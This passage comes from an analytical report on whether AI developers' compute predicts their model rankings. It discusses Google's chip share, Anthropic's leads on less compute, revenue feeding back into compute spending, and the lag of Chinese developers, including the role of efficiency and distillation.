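On average, Google's model rank was 1.6 places below its rank by chips owned and 1.0 below its rank by chips used. From the start of 2025 to August 13, 2026, the company with the most chips had the best model on ECI for only 39 of 590 days, which counts against the claim that the owner of the largest fleet leads. Coming second or third is much less surprising for a laboratory that had roughly as much compute as OpenAI and about a third more than Anthropic.

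How well Google's compute matches its model ranking depends on a guess about DeepMind's share of Google's chips. Epoch AI applies that share only to the 3.42 million H100e that Google had in operation at the end of 2025. If the share was a third, the low end of Epoch AI's plausible range, DeepMind had about 1.14 million H100e, slightly less than the median estimate for Anthropic. DeepMind would then have ranked third in both compute and models in mid-2026. If the share was two-thirds, DeepMind would clearly have had the most compute, and Google's slip in the model rankings would be harder to explain.

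### Training runs nobody can rank

Google has not published the training compute for any of the main Gemini models, so it is impossible to say whether its best models came from its largest training runs. Even the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra relies on reported chip counts and an assumed length of training, and Epoch AI lists no figure for 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

In July 2026, Google described work on its next generation of models as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google. This is the only evidence about Gemini 4's training compute. It suggests a very large run, but Google gave no compute figure, and it's unclear which Gemini 4 models came from it.

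Outsiders couldn't tell how far along Google was. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* took July 21 as the start of pretraining. It forecast a median general release date of June 15, 2027, with a 10% chance of release by March 15 of that year. Argon reached selected users ten weeks after July 21, and Neon was on public sale by November 18. Google may not regard either as the flagship. But Argon's training had probably begun well before July, because a large model normally takes longer than ten weeks to pretrain, tune and test.

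## Anthropic and the Chinese developers: high ranks on less compute

In June 2026 Anthropic took first place on ECI from OpenAI, which had spent more than twice as much on cloud computing the year before. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI spent $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion, so Anthropic's spending rose from 37% to 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus gives a similar 2025 figure of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, roughly triple the 2024 amount, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

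The gap in computing power was probably narrower. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic's computing power at 54% of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later.

### When Anthropic led

Anthropic has taken the lead on ECI three times. The dates and scores in Epoch AI's August 2026 table give the first two leads:

- Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days from February 29, 2024. It was one point ahead of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had finished training 18 months earlier.
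- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days from June 20, 2024, by 1.2 points over GPT-4o, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

The third lead began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and lasted at least until mid-August. It appears only in the September version of the table. All three leads were within the error bars.

Between the second and third leads, Anthropic's models mostly ranked about as high as its compute. It was fourth of the five developers in both in July 2025, and third in both that December. So Anthropic is a much clearer exception in 2024 and 2026 than in 2025.

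Anthropic did better on coding tests. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly beat OpenAI's o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified and was far ahead of the much larger GPT-4.5. By autumn 2026, rivals had caught up on some of these tests, and the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index and roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of ECI.

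### Proposed reasons

The usual explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding, and businesses do buy its models heavily for that purpose. genaipod's *The Money Machine* cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic received more than 50% of business spending on AI models for coding, against about 21% for OpenAI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Epoch AI accepts the order in which Menlo's surveys rank the companies but not the exact shares. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in around $2.5 billion a year by early 2026.

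A focus on coding explains the 2025 pattern well, since Anthropic was strong on coding tests while it ranked third or fourth on a general index. It explains less about 2026, when Anthropic led the general indexes too. Skill at long programming tasks may carry over to other work with software tools, but no direct test has measured how much.

Anthropic also used a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI did. OpenAI needs many chips to serve ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing. This narrows the compute gap between the two companies, but most of it remains. On the figures that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute in 2025.

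According to Fortune, Anthropic says it has found ways to train and run its models more efficiently. Anthropic has just raised money, which gives it good reason to make this claim, and the outside evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Grok 3 with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but the MIT study of 809 models found no measurable difference in efficiency between Anthropic and OpenAI up to March 2025.

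There is better evidence that Anthropic's newer models process long inputs efficiently. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the delay before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models began to answer grew with the square of the input's length. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost in proportion to the length. An input ten times as long would make the delay up to a hundred times as long for the GPT-5.6 models, but only about ten times as long for the Claude models. Coding agents read a lot of files, so this efficiency could save Anthropic many chips, although the delay doesn't directly measure how much computing a model uses.

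The last explanation is Anthropic's staff. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, so it started with people who knew how to train large models. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until five months later, so if the rumour is true, finding a working method was only a small part of the work needed to release one.

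### Good models brought revenue, and revenue bought chips

Good models can also lead to more compute, the reverse of the effect examined so far. Customers pay for the models, the revenue attracts investors, and the developer uses the money to rent more chips. Economists call this reverse causation, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show it quite clearly.

Most of the quarterly figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the prospectus. The others follow from them by subtraction or division. For example, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, or 2.08 times the cost of compute and infrastructure, which puts that cost at $5.56 billion.

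| Quarter | Revenue | Change | Compute and infrastructure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | | $2.9 billion | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | +132% | $3.4 billion | +15% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | +144% | $5.6 billion | +64% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | +47% | $9.9 billion | +78% |

In this period, revenue rose before compute spending did. Revenue more than doubled in the first quarter, while spending on compute hardly grew. Compute spending then grew faster in the second quarter and faster still in the third, when revenue growth was already slowing.

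Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 before both, in November 2025. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, suggest that the surge began because coding agents passed a critical threshold around that time. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of that year and $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Opus 4.5 ranked only third among the five developers' best models on ECI, so its quality at coding, not its general rank, probably brought in the money.

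Anthropic's managers describe the same sequence. In April 2026 the company agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the commitment was meant "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth" (Quartz, 2026). In May it rented Colossus 1. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at higher prices than in its usual contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending turned the previous quarter's $974 million profit into a loss. A company that had planned for this much demand would have signed cheaper contracts earlier. In February, Dario Amodei had said that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", according to Key Context.

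OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its spending grew steadily, tripling each year, it came to about $18 billion in the first half and $14 billion in the third quarter. On that assumption, Anthropic spent about 49% as much as OpenAI in the first half, when it took the lead on ECI, and about 72% as much in the third quarter. Some of the later increase reflects high prices rather than more chips, but Anthropic still did most of its catching up in spending after it had the better model.

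Before 2026, Anthropic paid for compute before it earned the revenue that the compute helped to produce. Its revenue in 2024 was about $0.4 billion, and it spent roughly six times that on compute. In 2025 its compute spending was still 1.6 times its revenue. Investors paid the difference. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, and arranged much of the debt for it before its revenue rose sharply. Some of the compute it added in 2026 may therefore have been on order already.

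Anthropic's investors, however, were paying in large part for its models. They valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September and $965 billion in May 2026. A developer with good models can raise money for chips from investors well before customers provide it.

### What this does to the 2026 correlations

Suppose five developers' models differ in quality only because some developers have better researchers. If better models earn more, and each developer spends the previous year's earnings on chips, then after a year the developer with the best model will have the most chips, the developer with the second-best model will have the second-most, and so on. The rank correlation between compute and model quality will be 1, even though the extra chips didn't improve the models.

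The real correlations show some signs of this. The quality of developers' best models in December 2024 correlates more strongly with the size of their fleets a year later (ρ = 0.9) than with the size of their fleets at the time (0.6). If Anthropic's fleet has since passed Google's, the correlation for late 2026 will rise again. That rise shouldn't count as new evidence that more compute leads to better models, because Anthropic reached the top first and rented most of the extra chips afterwards.

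Compute may still help developers build better models. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings revenue, revenue brings compute, and compute brings better AI. A correlation measured at one date combines the effect of compute on models with the effect of good models on compute, so it overstates how much compute contributed. Comparing models with the compute that developers had a year earlier removes only part of this problem, since a company with good models in 2024 was likely to have both more chips in 2025 and good models in 2026.

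Google, Meta and xAI provide a cleaner test because they didn't need a leading model to pay for a large fleet of chips. Google and Meta had advertising revenue, and xAI had Musk's ability to raise money. Google's models usually ranked lower than its compute did, as Meta's did throughout 2025, while xAI's briefly ranked far higher. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but their record supports the case for compute less than the correlation across all five developers does.

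### How far behind the Chinese developers were

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu AI. The table below compares some of their models with the highest-scoring model available at the time, using scores from the August 2026 ECI table. The lag is the time since any developer first released a model with at least the same score.

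| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Leader at the time | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 | o1, 142.7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.2 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | 8 |
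| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | No estimate | 153.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | No estimate | 152.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 7 |

From September 2025 to June 2026, the average lag was about seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a similar lag on a separate index of cybersecurity skills, where the best model with openly available weights, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. American developers may have held back better models, in which case the true lag was longer.

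DeepSeek-R1 was much closer to the lead. For five weeks after its release, only OpenAI had a better model on ECI. R1 took about an eighth as much training compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, but scored higher than both. DeepSeek's advantage was that it had copied the idea of a reasoning model before Anthropic, Meta and xAI released theirs. Once they did, DeepSeek fell further behind the lead.

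Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was only five points behind Claude Fable 5 on ECI and slightly ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Judging by the August scores, it came four to five months after the first model to reach its level. Sacra reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but that isn't enough information to calculate its training compute.

The leaders' training compute is mostly unknown. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, around 11 times as much as R1, and estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap in research spending may be larger. Denain and Wu found that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year and MiniMax $141 million. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, though the periods only partly overlap.

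### Whether efficiency can offset a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them, and considered three ways it might narrow the gap. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

A developer with less compute could invent better methods itself. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory that long texts take up and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for such savings, and a risky idea wastes less compute if it fails in a small training run. But testing ideas still takes compute, and richer companies pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, scaling laws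 and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concluded that richer developers are probably better placed to invent new methods.

A poorer developer could instead copy other developers' methods. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Using roughly half the compute, the team's system scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Richer developers can copy too, especially from Chinese companies that publish their models. Epoch AI also cites an economic study of companies working on similar technology, in which a 10%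 rise in other companies' research spending increased a company's own market value by 2–3%, a real benefit but much smaller than a factor of ten.

The third way is a loose form of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to pass on R1's skills to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. At perhaps 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens.

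The benefit of distillation depends a lot on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a set of mathematics problems. Very small models gained less. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability by several times. One piece of evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini compares less well on ECI, where it scored 4.2 points lower. At the rate seen in the Llama 3.1 models, a threefold cut in training compute would lower the score by the same amount.

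Distillation has other limits. A leading developer can keep its best model private, and a model needs its own trial and error in reinforcement learning to become good at reasoning. Epoch AI therefore doubted that efficiency could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, although it said another breakthrough like reasoning could change that.

The argument has some weak points. It is mostly about whether each method is worth a factor of ten on its own, but the benefits multiply. If distillation cut the compute needed fivefold, copying would have to cut it only twofold to close the gap. Reverse causation could also explain the list of inventions from rich companies, because Google and OpenAI may have attracted money and chips by having inventive researchers.

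The lags in the table allow a rough check. Epoch AI's best guess is that the whole field becomes ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model 6.7 months behind, like Kimi K2 Thinking, has an effective compute deficit of 10^(6.7/12), or about 3.6-fold. But its training run was about 16 times smaller than GPT-5's. This implies that Moonshot got roughly four times as much out of each FLOP as OpenAI did, which agrees well with Epoch AI's guess of several-fold savings. However, efficiency may be growing by anything from twofold to 50-fold a year, which would put Moonshot's advantage between about twofold and elevenfold. Only the top of that range would come close to cancelling a tenfold gap.

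### How large the gap has to be

OpenAI spent 2.4 to 2.7 times as much on compute as Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, and its fleet was 1.5 to 1.8 times as large. Anthropic still led ECI in both 2024 and 2026, so a gap of up to about threefold in total compute isn't enough to decide which developer is ahead. Similarly, the MIT study estimates that a training run three times as large as another has only a 70% chance of producing the better model.

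Where the gap in resources was tenfold or more, the richer developers have kept first place. As of August 2026, no Chinese model had led ECI, and Z.ai, whose research spending was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, was seven to nine months behind. Such a gap doesn't decide the lower places, though. In January 2025, DeepSeek passed four of the five richest developers for a few weeks.

Developers with more compute therefore probably start to rank consistently higher when their lead is somewhere between threefold and tenfold, but no developer discussed here has a well-measured gap of that size. The upper limit is also less certain because Chinese developers have had other disadvantages besides the number of their chips, such as American export controls and much lower revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic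 do.
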